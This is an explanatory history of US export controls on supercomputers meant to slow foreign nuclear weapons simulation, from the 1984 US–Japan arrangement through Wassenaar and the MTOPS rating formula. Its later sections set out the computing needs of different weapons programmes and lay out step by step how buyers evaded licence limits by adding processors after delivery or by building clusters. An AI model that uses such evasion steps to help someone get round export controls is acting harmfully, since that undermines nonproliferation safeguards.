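# Export controls on supercomputers to deny nuclear weapons simulation capability

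## Background: why computers were controlled as nuclear technology

Export controls on supercomputers let a government decide which foreign buyers may have the fastest computers its industry makes. The United States has applied such controls since the 1980s. Its concerns included codebreaking, missile design and submarine detection, but the most persistent was officials' fear that a state with a fast enough machine could simulate nuclear explosions that it could not, or would not, set off. In this context, a supercomputer, or high-performance computer (HPC), is any computer fast enough to fall under the special rules, so the category changed as computers improved. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, observed that desktops of the 1990s were as powerful as supercomputers of the 1980s.

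Computers are awkward to treat as nuclear technology. A centrifuge for enriching uranium has few other uses, but a computer that models a warhead can also forecast weather and simulate car crashes. Export law calls products with both civilian and military uses dual-use items, and by 1983 the US government kept a Nuclear Referral List with 64 categories of them. In *Controlling Exports of Dual-Use Nuclear-Related Equipment* (1983), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, identified computers as a particular problem because industry kept producing new types that buyers could adapt to nuclear work.

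### The argument for control

The reasoning was that states that had stopped testing nuclear weapons, or had never started, could use simulation for part of what tests would otherwise do. Simulation needed fast computers, which only a few companies in the United States and Japan made. If those companies refused to sell, a weapons programme should go more slowly.

In October 1989, while the administration of George H. W. Bush was weighing supercomputer sales to Brazil, India and Israel, Senator John Glenn warned the Senate that the absence of observed tests did not mean that proliferation had stopped. Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and the most persistent advocate of tight controls in Congress, said that "nations can acquire both a weapons capability and a nuclear arsenal" without exploding a device or even assembling one. Johnston takes this as a reference to simulated testing, and the title of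 Glenn's speech, "Supercomputers and Superbombs", supports that reading.

Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, made the fuller case in The Washington Post (1990). He conceded that a country could build its first atomic bomb without a supercomputer, but he worried about the next stage, when designers want lighter and more efficient warheads, few tests, and long-range missiles to carry them. As evidence he cited a Department of Energy estimate that designing the high-explosive part of a 1955 weapon had taken about 180 physical tests, against fewer than five by 1990. That estimate covers only tests of the conventional charge that squeezes the nuclear core, which any state can run in secret. It does not show how far a computer can replace a nuclear explosion.

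*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes a weakness in the argument for controlling computers as nuclear technology. Programs that simulate a nuclear explosion depend on data from real ones, and the few states that have such data guard it closely. Russia and China had decades of test results and could make good use of a fast computer immediately, but they already had arsenals. Brazil had no test results, and India had exploded one device, in 1974. A fast computer alone would therefore do least for the countries that Glenn and Milhollin most wanted to keep from getting the bomb.

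The claim about supply was sound at first. When the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales in 1984, no other country sold supercomputers. According to Johnston, the machines were also large and few, and they needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so a buyer could hardly acquire or run one in secret. He judges that the system worked until the middle or late 1980s. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) found American and Japanese companies still dominant in the early 1990s, but it also described an Indian state centre in Pune that was producing a parallel computer from British-designed chips.

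No serious observer claimed that refusing exports would do more than delay other countries' nuclear weapons work, and the case for refusing them could expire. A 1998 Stanford University study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, examined whether the policy's premises still held: that some security problems cannot be solved well without high-performance computers, that countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems, and that the machines have features that make them controllable. If any one of these premises is false, the control has costs but no benefit.

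### The end of testing

The computer controls predate the test ban, but the ban made them more important. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and declared a moratorium the following year. Britain stopped testing in 1991, the United States in September 1992, and France and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It has never entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. The Department of Energy turned to simulation to maintain the American stockpile, through its Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative. Russian officials then told Washington that they needed American computers for the same purpose, to keep their own weapons safe and reliable without tests. The Clinton administration turned down the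 export applications. Critics in the United States feared that Russia would use the computers to develop new warheads, since a machine that can check an old warhead can also help to design a new one.

### Who decides an export

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular export. The exporter applies to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on dual-use goods. Commerce can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. For many sales, the regulations offer a licence exception, which lets the exporter ship without applying if it certifies that the sale meets stated conditions. Much of the later history of computer controls concerns which sales should need a licence and which should qualify for an exception.

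Commerce does not decide sensitive cases alone. It consults the Defense, Energy and State Departments, and until 1999 it also consulted the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small body that then became part of State. A department that objects can take the dispute up through interagency committees and, in the end, to the president. For computers, Commerce also had published criteria. As Milhollin listed them in 1990, the buyer's country had to:

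- belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them;
- have all its nuclear activities under international inspection;
- have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States;
- support nonproliferation in its public statements and policies;
- cooperate generally on nonproliferation matters.

By his reading, Brazil, India and Israel met none of the five, and officials were considering the sales anyway.

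The arrangement gave the leading role to a department that also promotes exports. GAO reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) that the government had granted exporters more than 1,500 licences to sell dual-use goods, most of them fast computers, to eight countries suspected of working on nuclear weapons. It also found that the department had not shared some of the sensitive applications with the Energy Department. The total is less alarming than critics made it sound, because it counts licences for many kinds of computers, not for supercomputers in weapons laboratories. The missing referrals are more serious, because the Energy Department runs the American weapons laboratories and knows best what a designer can do with a given machine.

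### From CoCom to Wassenaar

A refusal by one supplier achieves little if another supplier takes the order. To prevent this in sales to the Soviet bloc, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris in 1949. Its members kept a common list of controlled goods and consulted often, and any one of them could block a sale by another. CoCom's main target was Soviet military power, but its controls also served nonproliferation. According to testimony to Congress in *Reauthorization of the Export Administration Act* (1994), they did so even before the NPT existed, through a list of atomic energy goods.

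CoCom's controls did not cover exports to countries such as India, Israel or Brazil. The 1984 arrangement between the United States and Japan filled that gap, and McLoughlin and Fergusson call it the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers explicitly for nonproliferation. Accounts of its terms differ. Milhollin described a promise not to sell to developing countries that had rejected the NPT. A White House statement of June 1991, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), describes softer terms: strict safeguards against misuse, consultation between the two governments before each sale to a country of concern, and denial of some applications. American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced the guidelines loosely. But when the United States relaxed its own limit in 1993 without Japan's agreement, the Japanese government protested and kept a stricter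 one.

CoCom dissolved at the end of March 1994, when its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in July 1996, also has common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but it is voluntary and names no target country. Members report certain transfers twice a year and tell one another of certain refusals within 60 days. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and no member can veto another's sale. The arrangement does not forbid an "undercut", in which one member sells what another has just refused. After 1994, the United States could still deny a buyer an American computer, but it had to persuade other governments to deny a comparable foreign one.

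### Nonproliferation against exports

Successive administrations openly wanted both to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to sell computers. In September 1993 President Clinton wrote to Edward McCracken, the head of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, that he wanted a policy that kept dangerous technologies out of the wrong hands "without unfairly burdening American commerce". At a U.S. Senate hearing in June 1997 one speaker quoted the letter and said that the policy had done precisely the opposite of what he intended. By then Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had American supercomputers, and four of the five that the speaker counted had come from Silicon Graphics.

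The computer makers Cray, IBM, Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics led the campaign for looser rules, along with their trade associations. The Commerce Department and members of Congress from computer-making states such as California and Massachusetts supported them. Their central argument was foreign availability, meaning that a buyer can get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the control system. They argued that refusing a licence in such cases lost a sale without denying the buyer the technology. Licensing delays also hurt the companies. A Sun executive told Congress in 1994 that the company's products had an average life of 18 months, and a licence review could take up a good part of that. The Council on Competitiveness, a group that favoured freer trade, estimated that the remaining computer controls meant about $640 million in lost sales and 12,240 lost jobs.

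Glenn, Milhollin and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency took the other side, later joined by Floyd Spence, the Republican who chaired the House National Security Committee. Johnston records two replies to the argument from foreign availability. One was that Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear powers to assist any non-nuclear state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons, so what other suppliers do is legally irrelevant. This argument is weaker than its advocates wanted, because a sale to a university is not obviously assistance to a bomb programme, and the clause does not cover sales to Russia or China, which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

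They also replied that the United States should bear the cost of acting alone while it persuaded other suppliers to follow. This approach had a precedent. In 1978 Congress made international inspection a condition of American nuclear exports, and the European and Russian suppliers eventually adopted the same condition. But that took 12 years, enough time for eight generations of computers at Sun's rate.

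The departments' positions changed over time. Under Ronald Reagan, the Pentagon vetoed all the sales to Brazil, India and Israel. By 1990, according to Milhollin, the Pentagon, Commerce and State favoured them, and only the arms control agency and the Energy Department still opposed them. In *Fire Sale* (The New York Times, 1995), he cited federal officials who said that the Pentagon was now urging the White House to reduce controls on sales to Russia and China as well. The officials opposed the change, but the administration announced looser rules that October.

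Evidence rarely settled the dispute between trade advocates and their opponents, because both could use the same case. India applied for a Cray supercomputer, waited for years and then built its own. Neither side could show what India would have done with the Cray. Trade advocates called the case a total failure of licensing, since Cray had lost a customer and gained a competitor. Their opponents answered that the wait had set back India's covert weapons work, and that a country that has to build its own machine plainly could not buy one elsewhere.

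For most of the 1990s, exporters prevailed over supporters of tight controls. One of those supporters told Johnston that at most one per cent of Congress backed unilateral controls. The news from Russia and reports of American supercomputers in China changed the politics within months, and in November 1997 Congress tightened the rules over the administration's objections.

### Timeline

- **1984:** US-Japan supercomputer arrangement
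- **1988:** first statutory definition of a supercomputer for US export licensing
- **June 1991:** US-Japan statement on safeguards and consultation
- **September 1992:** start of the US test moratorium
- **March 1994:** end of CoCom
- **January 1996:** US country tiers for computer exports
- **July 1996:** Wassenaar Arrangement
- **September 1996:** CTBT opens for signature
- **November 1997:** US law requiring advance notice of computer sales to countries of concern
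- **May 1999:** public version of the Cox Report on China
- **2006:** new US measure of computer performance
- **February 2015:** US listing of Chinese supercomputing centres
- **October 2022:** first broad US controls on AI chips
- **October 2023:** revised performance measure for AI chips
- **January 2026:** revised US licence review for AI chips sold to China

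## What computing adds to a nuclear weapons programme, and how much it takes

When the Clinton administration loosened export controls on computers in January 1996, it had not assessed what a foreign weapons programme could do with a faster machine. GAO reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories had collected evidence on the question, but that the officials who set the new limits did not use it. A former Pentagon official said the Pentagon had not made a threat assessment because nobody had asked for one.

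In December 1997, the House Committee on National Security directed the Energy and Defense Departments to examine the risks of selling computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, was the export rules' measure of a computer's speed. The Energy Department finished its study of nuclear weapons in June 1998. The Defense Department was still working on its study in September, partly because it had waited until July for information from the Commerce Department. At that point, nuclear weapons were therefore the only military use for which the government had worked out which countries would gain and how much computing power they would need to do so.

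### Four kinds of weapons programme

The fullest public summary of the Energy Department's study is in GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998). The department concluded that a computer's value to a weapons programme depends on how complex the weapon is and, even more, on whether the programme has good data from relevant tests. The answer differs a good deal from one kind of state to another:

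- A new nuclear state could probably produce only rudimentary weapons of fairly simple design, and personal computers are adequate for those.
- A state with a few tests has more use for speed. India and Pakistan both exploded devices in May 1998, and the department thought that the new data might let them make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.
- A state that is modernising tested designs can gain the most. The department put China in this position, particularly if a ban stopped all nuclear testing.
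- A state that maintains an ageing arsenal without tests can use computers to check that its weapons still work. Russia would gain confidence in its stockpile this way, but less than China would gain, because Russia had a long record of tests to draw on.

Computing adds most when a country has a hard design problem and some test data, but not enough to solve the problem without simulation. The benefit therefore does not rise steadily with the size of the arsenal. A beginner has a simple problem and little data. Russia had a hard problem, but its test results already answered much of it. China was between the two. It wanted smaller and lighter warheads, and it had enough test results to make simulation worthwhile but too few to do without it. By 1996 China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

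### Estimates by test record and type of weapon

*High Performance Computers*, the computing chapter of the Cox Report, quantifies the same idea in a table. A House Select Committee under Representative Christopher Cox issued the report, which is about China, in 1999. The committee took the figures from a briefing that Thomas Cook of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, prepared for Congress in September 1998. The figures are in MTOPS, and the countries are those the committee listed.

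| Test record | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and ageing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test data | 200–400 (US, UK, France, Russia, China) | 200–400 (US, UK, France, Russia) | 400–10,000 (US, UK, France, Russia; China if it had obtained American or Russian test codes) |
| Some test data | 400–1,000 (no country) | 1,000–4,000 (China, India, Pakistan) | 4,000–1,000,000 (China, for some designs) |
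| No test data | 400–4,000 (North Korea) | 4,000–10,000 (Israel) | More than 1,000,000 (China, for some designs) |

"Some test data" means one to six tests per class of warhead. The bottom row covers designs that had few proof-of-concept tests, or that were not tested after their components had aged for ten years.

As the right-hand column shows, an advanced weapon requires at most 10,000 MTOPS with a full set of test results, but more than a million without test data. A full set of results therefore reduces the computer speed needed at least a hundredfold. Without test data, the type of weapon makes an even larger difference, as a rudimentary weapon requires at most 4,000 MTOPS, compared with more than a million for an advanced one.

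The figures are rough. For advanced weapons, one range spans a factor of 25 and another a factor of 250. The range for North Korea goes up to 4,000 MTOPS, although the Energy Department had found three months earlier that personal computers were enough for a simple weapon. These findings are consistent if the low end of the range is what a programme needs and the high end is what its scientists would like to have, but the committee did not draw that distinction.

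China appears in five of the nine cells, with requirements ranging from 200 MTOPS to more than one million, and the committee admitted that it was unclear where China's real requirements fell. According to the committee's text, computers rated between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS are useful for two-dimensional models, which may be good enough for modest changes to a warhead that a state has already tested. The committee could not say what speed was best even for this work. It thought that a state would need full three-dimensional models and a computer of one million MTOPS or more to make substantial changes without testing or to predict how a warhead ages.

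### Why the third dimension costs so much

Most of the jump from thousands of MTOPS to a million follows from arithmetic that applies to any physical simulation, whether of weather or a car crash. The program divides space into cells and time into short steps. At each step, it calculates how neighbouring cells change the conditions in each cell, such as pressure and temperature.

A two-dimensional grid with 1,000 cells on each side has a million cells, while a three-dimensional grid with the same spacing has a billion. If the number of time steps stays the same, the three-dimensional run takes 1,000 times as much computation.

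As a simulation's cells get smaller, the computing work grows faster than the number of cells. In many of these programs, a disturbance must not cross more than about one cell in a single time step, or the calculation becomes unstable. Halving the width of the cells therefore means halving the time step, which doubles the number of steps. In two dimensions there are also four times as many cells, so the work grows 8 times. In three dimensions there are eight times as many cells, so it grows 16 times. In general, with *N* cells along each side and *d* dimensions, the work grows as *N* to the power *d* + 1.

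Suppose, purely for illustration, that each cell needs 1,000 operations per step and that a run has 10,000 steps:

- In two dimensions the run takes ten trillion operations, which a computer of 5,000 MTOPS could finish in about 33 minutes at its theoretical speed.
- In three dimensions the same computer would need 23 days.
- A computer of one million MTOPS would finish the three-dimensional run in under three hours.

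Real programs are slower than this. On the parallel computers of the late 1990s they typically reached 10 to 20 per cent of the theoretical speed, and at 10 per cent the 23 days become nearly eight months. Memory is also an obstacle, because a problem that does not fit in the computer's memory may not run at all, however long the user is willing to wait. If the program stores 20 numbers for each cell at 8 bytes apiece, the flat grid takes 160 megabytes and the solid one 160 gigabytes.

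The committee's figures imply a 100- to 500-fold increase, from 2,000–10,000 MTOPS to a million. That is somewhat less than the factor of 1,000 in the example, but the right order of magnitude. A laboratory can manage with the smaller increase by using a coarser grid in three dimensions or letting its runs take longer.

The same arithmetic shows that a modest increase in speed makes little difference. A computer of 7,000 MTOPS is three and a half times as fast as one of 2,000, the two ends of the range that Congress had asked about. In a two-dimensional simulation, the extra speed lets a scientist make the cells about a third narrower in the same running time. The owner of the slower computer can get the same detail by waiting three and a half times as long. The committee acknowledged that many programs run on less powerful hardware, with some loss of detail and longer running times. But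 the longer waits add up, because designers usually run a simulation many times, changing one value at a time and comparing the results. A study of a hundred overnight runs on the faster computer would take close to a year on the slower one.

### Why a faster computer is not enough

A detailed simulation can still be wrong. Scientists validate a program by using it to simulate a past test and comparing the computed result with the measured one. The more a new design differs from the tested one, the less a match on the old test supports the simulation of the new one.

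The American laboratories met the same limit, even with the best computers in the world. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that early American programs for simulating weapons worked in one dimension, or in two by assuming that a weapon is symmetrical around an axis. Their predictions were unreliable until scientists adjusted the programs to fit underground tests, with separate adjustments for individual designs. After that, the programs could handle small changes to a tested weapon but not large ones, and they might fail even if only the manufacturing process or the age of the weapon had changed.

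Nuclear explosions release so much energy, so quickly, that a small error in the starting conditions can become a large error in the predicted yield. Weapon materials also deteriorate unevenly as they age, and a program that assumes symmetry cannot properly represent an uneven fault. This is the main reason a state that has given up testing wants three-dimensional models.

A programme with no relevant tests can therefore buy a computer, run a detailed model and get a precise answer, but have no good way of knowing whether the answer is right. Another country's test results would help. The Cox committee judged that China would need far less computing power if it had stolen American test data.

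Simulation software and the people who can write it are scarce too. In *ASCI and National Security* (Science & Technology Review, 1998), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that over a hundred of its physicists, engineers and computer scientists were writing hundreds of smaller programs and joining them into full weapon simulations. They had to replace simplified physics with more exact treatments, make the programs run efficiently on new kinds of computer, and check the results against non-nuclear experiments and archived test data. Livermore had been designing weapons for more than 40 years by then. A newer programme would have fewer specialists, even if it obtained a faster computer.

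The United States wanted far more powerful hardware for this work than anything in the export debate. The Department of Energy's *President Clinton Announces DOE Partnership with Computer Companies* (1998) describes $50 million in contracts towards a machine that could perform 30 trillion operations per second by 2001. That is roughly 30 million MTOPS, about 3,000 times the rating of the fastest American computers that China had legally bought by then. The whole American arsenal dates from before any American laboratory had simulated the first stage of a nuclear weapon's explosion in three dimensions. Livermore completed the first such simulation, the department later stated in a text that Disarmament Diplomacy reprinted.

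There is no obvious point at which a weapons laboratory has enough computing. The Cox committee's figure of a million MTOPS is a trillion operations per second. In 2023 the National Academies found that even machines a million times faster could not fully resolve some of the processes in a modern weapon. In their view, how much computing is enough depends on what the simulation is for. Comparing different assumptions with experiments was already routine, but accurately simulating every relevant length and time scale was not possible. An estimate such as "4,000 to 10,000 MTOPS" is better read as a judgement about how much uncertainty a programme will accept than as a physical requirement.

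### The case that computers hardly matter

The best-known sceptic was Jack Worlton, a computing specialist from Los Alamos. He had already examined common beliefs about supercomputers in *A Philosophy of Supercomputing* (Worlton, 1981), a lecture at a conference that the two weapons laboratories sponsored. In June 1990, while Washington was arguing over the sales to Brazil, India and Israel, his own firm published his report *Some Myths About High Performance Computers*, about their role in making nuclear weapons. As the title suggests, he thought people exaggerated the connection.

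The early history of nuclear weapons strongly supports the sceptics. Manhattan Project scientists designed the first atomic bombs with desk calculators and punched-card machines. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, using computers many thousands of times slower than any 1990s desktop. Others could therefore repeat this work without a supercomputer, and later states could also draw on a good deal of published physics. Even the Cox committee, which wanted tighter controls, conceded that high-performance computers are not necessary to design nuclear warheads.

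The Commerce Department made a broader version of the argument when it commented on GAO's report. It said computers were not a "choke point" for military production, because many security tasks ran well enough on ordinary computers whose export nobody could control, and a fast computer would not by itself improve a country's weapons industry. When GAO asked for the research behind this view, Commerce cited only a 1995 Stanford University study. GAO replied that the Pentagon listed high-performance computing among its critical technologies and credited it with much of America's military lead. This only partly answers Commerce, which was asking how much fast computers would help a country without the data, programs and specialists that the Pentagon already had.

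The later history of American weapons gave supporters of controls a better argument. The devices of 1945 were crude and heavy. As designers made weapons lighter and more powerful, with less nuclear material, the calculations became too complicated for people with mechanical calculators, and the weapons laboratories became some of the most important early customers for electronic computers. Los Alamos began exploring the hydrogen bomb during the war, but developing it took until 1952, partly because of a shortage of computing power. The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb* said that American designers no longer physically tested any nuclear or missile design until they had optimised it by simulation. The Project was particularly worried about India, where it thought supercomputers could speed up the development of long-range missiles with hydrogen bombs that threatened all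 of China.

Both accounts are accurate, and testing explains much of the disagreement between them. The American designers of the 1950s had little computing power, but they could explode a device, measure what happened and try again. A state willing to test can do the same with a cheap computer. For a state that cannot test, or wants to keep its testing secret, simulation is one of the few other ways to get the information. Worlton's objection is therefore strongest against controls meant to stop a first bomb, and much weaker against controls on states that want advanced warheads under a test ban.

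In October 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban's Failure* reported one expert's view that it was still an open question whether even the United States could replace tests of a new design with simulation, although American laboratories were by then modifying and certifying warheads without nuclear tests. A laboratory with results from a thousand tests can take risks with a modified design that a laboratory with results from five or six probably cannot.

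### Which programmes a limit could slow

An export limit affects a weapons programme only if the programme can use a computer above the limit and cannot get one elsewhere. Such a limit does not affect a new nuclear state with a simple design, because personal computers meet its needs and no government proposed to license all of them.

India and Pakistan were better targets for the controls, at least briefly. The Energy Department's range for them, 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, straddled the 2,000 MTOPS threshold at which the rules began to restrict sales to military and weapons buyers in such countries. American officials believed that India's own computers already reached about 2,000, so the controls could deny it mainly the upper part of the range. The Wisconsin Project's *Helping Others Build the Bomb* argued that keeping even machines below 7,000 MTOPS from Chinese, Indian and Pakistani bomb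 makers was worthwhile, and feasible at least until 2000. Supporters of the controls were thus promising a few years of delay, which could still matter for two countries that had just tested and were deciding what to build next.

Computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS could speed up China's two-dimensional studies of modest changes to tested warheads, and an export limit in that range would have slowed Chinese designers and made their studies less detailed. Full three-dimensional modelling required a machine about a hundred times as fast as the best that American companies had sold to China, so a limit of 100,000 MTOPS would have kept such a machine out of reach just as effectively as a limit of 2,000. The needs of three-dimensional modelling, which supporters of tight controls often cited, therefore justify restricting only the very fastest computers, unless a buyer can link hundreds of slower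 ones to work on one problem.

A limit on computer exports had the least to offer against Russia. The Cox committee estimated that a state with full test data needs between 400 and 10,000 MTOPS for its advanced and ageing weapons. A limit strict enough to block some computers in that range could leave Russian scientists somewhat less sure of their stockpile, but Russia would still have the weapons it had already tested. It is also unclear whether this would make the United States safer, because a government that doubts its warheads has a reason to resume testing.

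*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 Stanford study of the policy's premises, concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. The study found that it was increasingly hard to name a use that was extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that would suffer badly without a level of computing that governments could still control. Nuclear modelling illustrates the difficulty, because the states best able to exploit a fast computer had test data that reduced their need for it. Those that in theory needed one most were the least able to trust the results.

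The range in dispute also widened. In June 1998 the Energy Department was studying computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. By February 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to know what would happen if the government stopped controlling computers between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information* (2000) considered both how useful each class of computer was for weapons design and how controllable it was, and separately examined clusters that a buyer could assemble from commercial parts.

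## Measuring a computer for control, and how linked machines defeated the measure

Officials could argue over 2,000 or 40,000 MTOPS only because the export rules contained a formula that gave every computer a single rating. The exporter had to work out the rating before the sale, and a government auditor had to be able to check it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), such a formula must also be easy to complete, be independent of software and produce one number per computer. These requirements ruled out the obvious method of timing a test program on the machine. Exporters instead calculated the hardware's theoretical performance from the maker's specifications.

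### Composite theoretical performance

From August 1991 until April 2006 the formula was composite theoretical performance (CTP), with results in MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) set out the method in a technical note to the export regulations. The calculation starts from the "computing element", usually a unit that does one kind of arithmetic. A processor that can add and multiply in the same clock cycle counts as two elements. The exporter then takes three steps:

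1. **Find each element's rate, *R*,** in millions of operations per second. An element that finishes one operation in every cycle of a 100-megahertz clock has a rate of 100.
2. **Adjust for word length,** the number of bits in each number the element handles. The theoretical performance is TP = *R* × *L*, where *L* = 1/3 + (word length)/96. *L* is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. If an element can handle several lengths, the exporter uses the one with the highest result.
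3. **Add the elements together, fastest first:** CTP = TP₁ + *C*₂ × TP₂ + … + *C*ₙ × TPₙ. The coefficient *C* is a discount on every element after the first.

For elements that share a memory, *C* is 0.75. For elements with separate memories, it falls as the machine grows: 0.75 for elements up to the 32nd, 0.60 for the 33rd to the 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to the 256th and 0.30 for any after that. The exporter also reduces *C* if the links between the memories carry less than 20 megabytes a second.

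Take an invented machine of a type common in the mid-1990s, with 16 processors that share one memory. Each processor runs at 100 megahertz and finishes one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per cycle. To keep the example short, it ignores the units for whole-number arithmetic. The machine has 32 elements, each with a TP of 100:

CTP = 100 + (31 × 0.75 × 100) = 2,425 MTOPS

Simple addition would give 3,200, so the discount is about a quarter. If each processor had its own memory and fast, specially designed links to the others, the rating would fall to 2,144. With links of 10 megabytes a second, it would be about 1,488, below the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in China or India.

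The formula made some allowance for the speed of the connections inside a machine, but only up to 20 megabytes a second. By the late 1990s several commercial networks carried more than 100, so a buyer could get a much faster connection without changing the machine's rating.

Word length distorted the measure in another way. Makers of ordinary processors added instructions for sound and video that split a wide unit into several narrow ones. If each unit in the example could do two 32-bit additions in place of one 64-bit addition, its TP would rise from 100 to 133, but it would be no faster at the 64-bit arithmetic that most scientific programs depend on. The Bureau of Industry and Security eventually concluded that counting short-word operations overstated the scientific capability of such computers by up to a factor of two.

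### What a theoretical rating leaves out

Computer makers also advertise a theoretical maximum called peak performance. They count the 64-bit additions and multiplications that the hardware can finish in a given time, usually one clock cycle. A processor in IBM's SP-1, a parallel computer of the early 1990s, ran at 62.5 megahertz and could finish one addition and one multiplication per cycle, for a peak of 125 million operations a second. According to Netlib, an online library of mathematical software, the manufacturer guarantees only that programs will not exceed the peak, which is like a speed of light for the computer.

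Programs usually run well below the peak because the arithmetic units have to wait for data. A computer moves 24 bytes to add two 64-bit numbers and store the result, so 100 million additions a second require 2.4 gigabytes a second. If the memory can deliver only 600 megabytes a second, and the program does not reuse numbers already inside the processor, the arithmetic unit is idle three-quarters of the time, but this does not lower the computer's CTP.

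In its December 2000 report on computer controls, GAO said that MTOPS failed to capture factors such as memory retrieval times, methods of interconnection and the speed of internal data channels. It found that the rating depended heavily, perhaps entirely, on the processor's clock rate. Experts from government, industry and universities had met in December 1997 to review whether the measure was still adequate. They found that the performance of delivered systems could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen. They still considered MTOPS adequate for a single element and advised a review every two years.

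Software matters at least as much. A well-tuned program on a 1990s Cray supercomputer could reach 80 to 90 per cent of peak performance, while programs on parallel machines typically reached 10 to 20 per cent. Two computers with the same peak could therefore differ in speed by a factor of four or more on the same problem. CTP's coefficients corrected for part of this gap by heavily discounting large parallel machines, but they applied the same discount whether a program ran well in parallel or hardly ran at all.

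An error of a factor of two might be tolerable in a rough screening rule, because some of the Energy Department's estimates of what weapons programmes needed spanned a factor of four or more. The more serious problem was that a buyer could change the machine after the exporter had rated it.

### Adding processors after delivery

Many computers of the 1990s had empty slots for more processors, and customers liked to start small and expand. The same design let a buyer avoid a licence:

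1. The buyer orders a machine with some of its slots empty, so that its rating is below the limit.
2. The exporter rates it as shipped and sends it without a licence.
3. The buyer purchases more processors, each of which is also below the limit.
4. The buyer installs them, and the machine now exceeds the limit.

The invented machine above rates 1,975 MTOPS with 13 processors and 2,425 with 16, so adding three common processors would take it over the 2,000 MTOPS threshold. In November 1998 the Pentagon described a similar way around the rule requiring exporters to give advance notice of sales. An exporter could give notice of a system below 7,000 MTOPS, and the buyer could later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS without anyone having to report them.

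The regulations addressed upgrades by covering circuit boards specially designed to combine processors into a machine above the limit. The 2006 version also forbids exporters from using the licence exception for items they know will have that effect. But a shop that sells thousands of processors seldom knows how a customer who buys three will use them.

Many machines can take only a limited number of processors, so the government could calculate the most computing power a buyer could get by expanding one of them. It had no such upper limit for a buyer who linked ordinary computers together.

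### Building a cluster

Clustering means linking many ordinary computers so that they work on one problem. In the late 1990s it required four things:

1. **Computers.** The buyer obtains personal computers or workstations, each far below any export limit.
2. **A network.** A switch cost about $2,000 at the time, an interface card about $1,500 and a cable about $100.
3. **System software.** The Linux operating system was free on the internet, and so were standard programs that pass messages between machines.
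4. **A divided problem.** The programmer splits the data among the computers and writes instructions for exchanging results.

In April 1998 staff at Los Alamos built a cluster called Avalon in four days, from 70 commercial processors, for $150,000. Its rating was 37,905 MTOPS, nearly four times that of the fastest American computers legally exported to China.

The fourth step is the hard one. If 64 computers share the three-dimensional simulation with 1,000 cells on each side, each gets a block of 250 cells on a side, or 15.6 million cells. Most cells need information only from neighbours in the same block, but those on the block's six faces, about 2.4 per cent, need values from other computers after every time step. With 1,000 computers, each block has a million cells, and 6 per cent of them lie on the faces. Each computer has less to calculate, but a larger share of its work depends on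 the network. At some point adding more computers gives little extra speed, and this happens sooner on a slow network.

Some problems avoid this difficulty. A laboratory running the same small simulation a thousand times with different starting values can give each computer its own run, and the computers barely need to communicate. Specialists call such problems "embarrassingly parallel". Much of a weapons designer's work consists of such repeated runs, and a cluster suits this work if each run fits in one computer's memory.

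### How much a cluster was worth

In August 1995, while the Clinton administration was preparing to loosen the controls, a panel of specialists at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, expected that by 1996 users could link systems with a combined 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS. With six months to a year of work, users could make the linked systems approximate a single computer of 20,000 MTOPS, but only on one problem or a narrow set of problems. The result would be awkward to use and could not compete commercially.

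By that estimate, a cluster delivered a quarter to a half of its nominal power. Linking machines could therefore allow some evasion of controls on computers between 10,000 and about 20,000 MTOPS, but the panel thought it was difficult to exceed that range this way except for embarrassingly parallel problems. It thought the security risk depended on whether any critical military problem needed a computer in that range and could not run on linked machines.

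The estimate was reasonable, but the evidence for it was thin. The institute's officials later told government auditors that specialists had discussed the question at several meetings and that the institute had kept no documentation from them. The institute supplied four articles to support the estimate.

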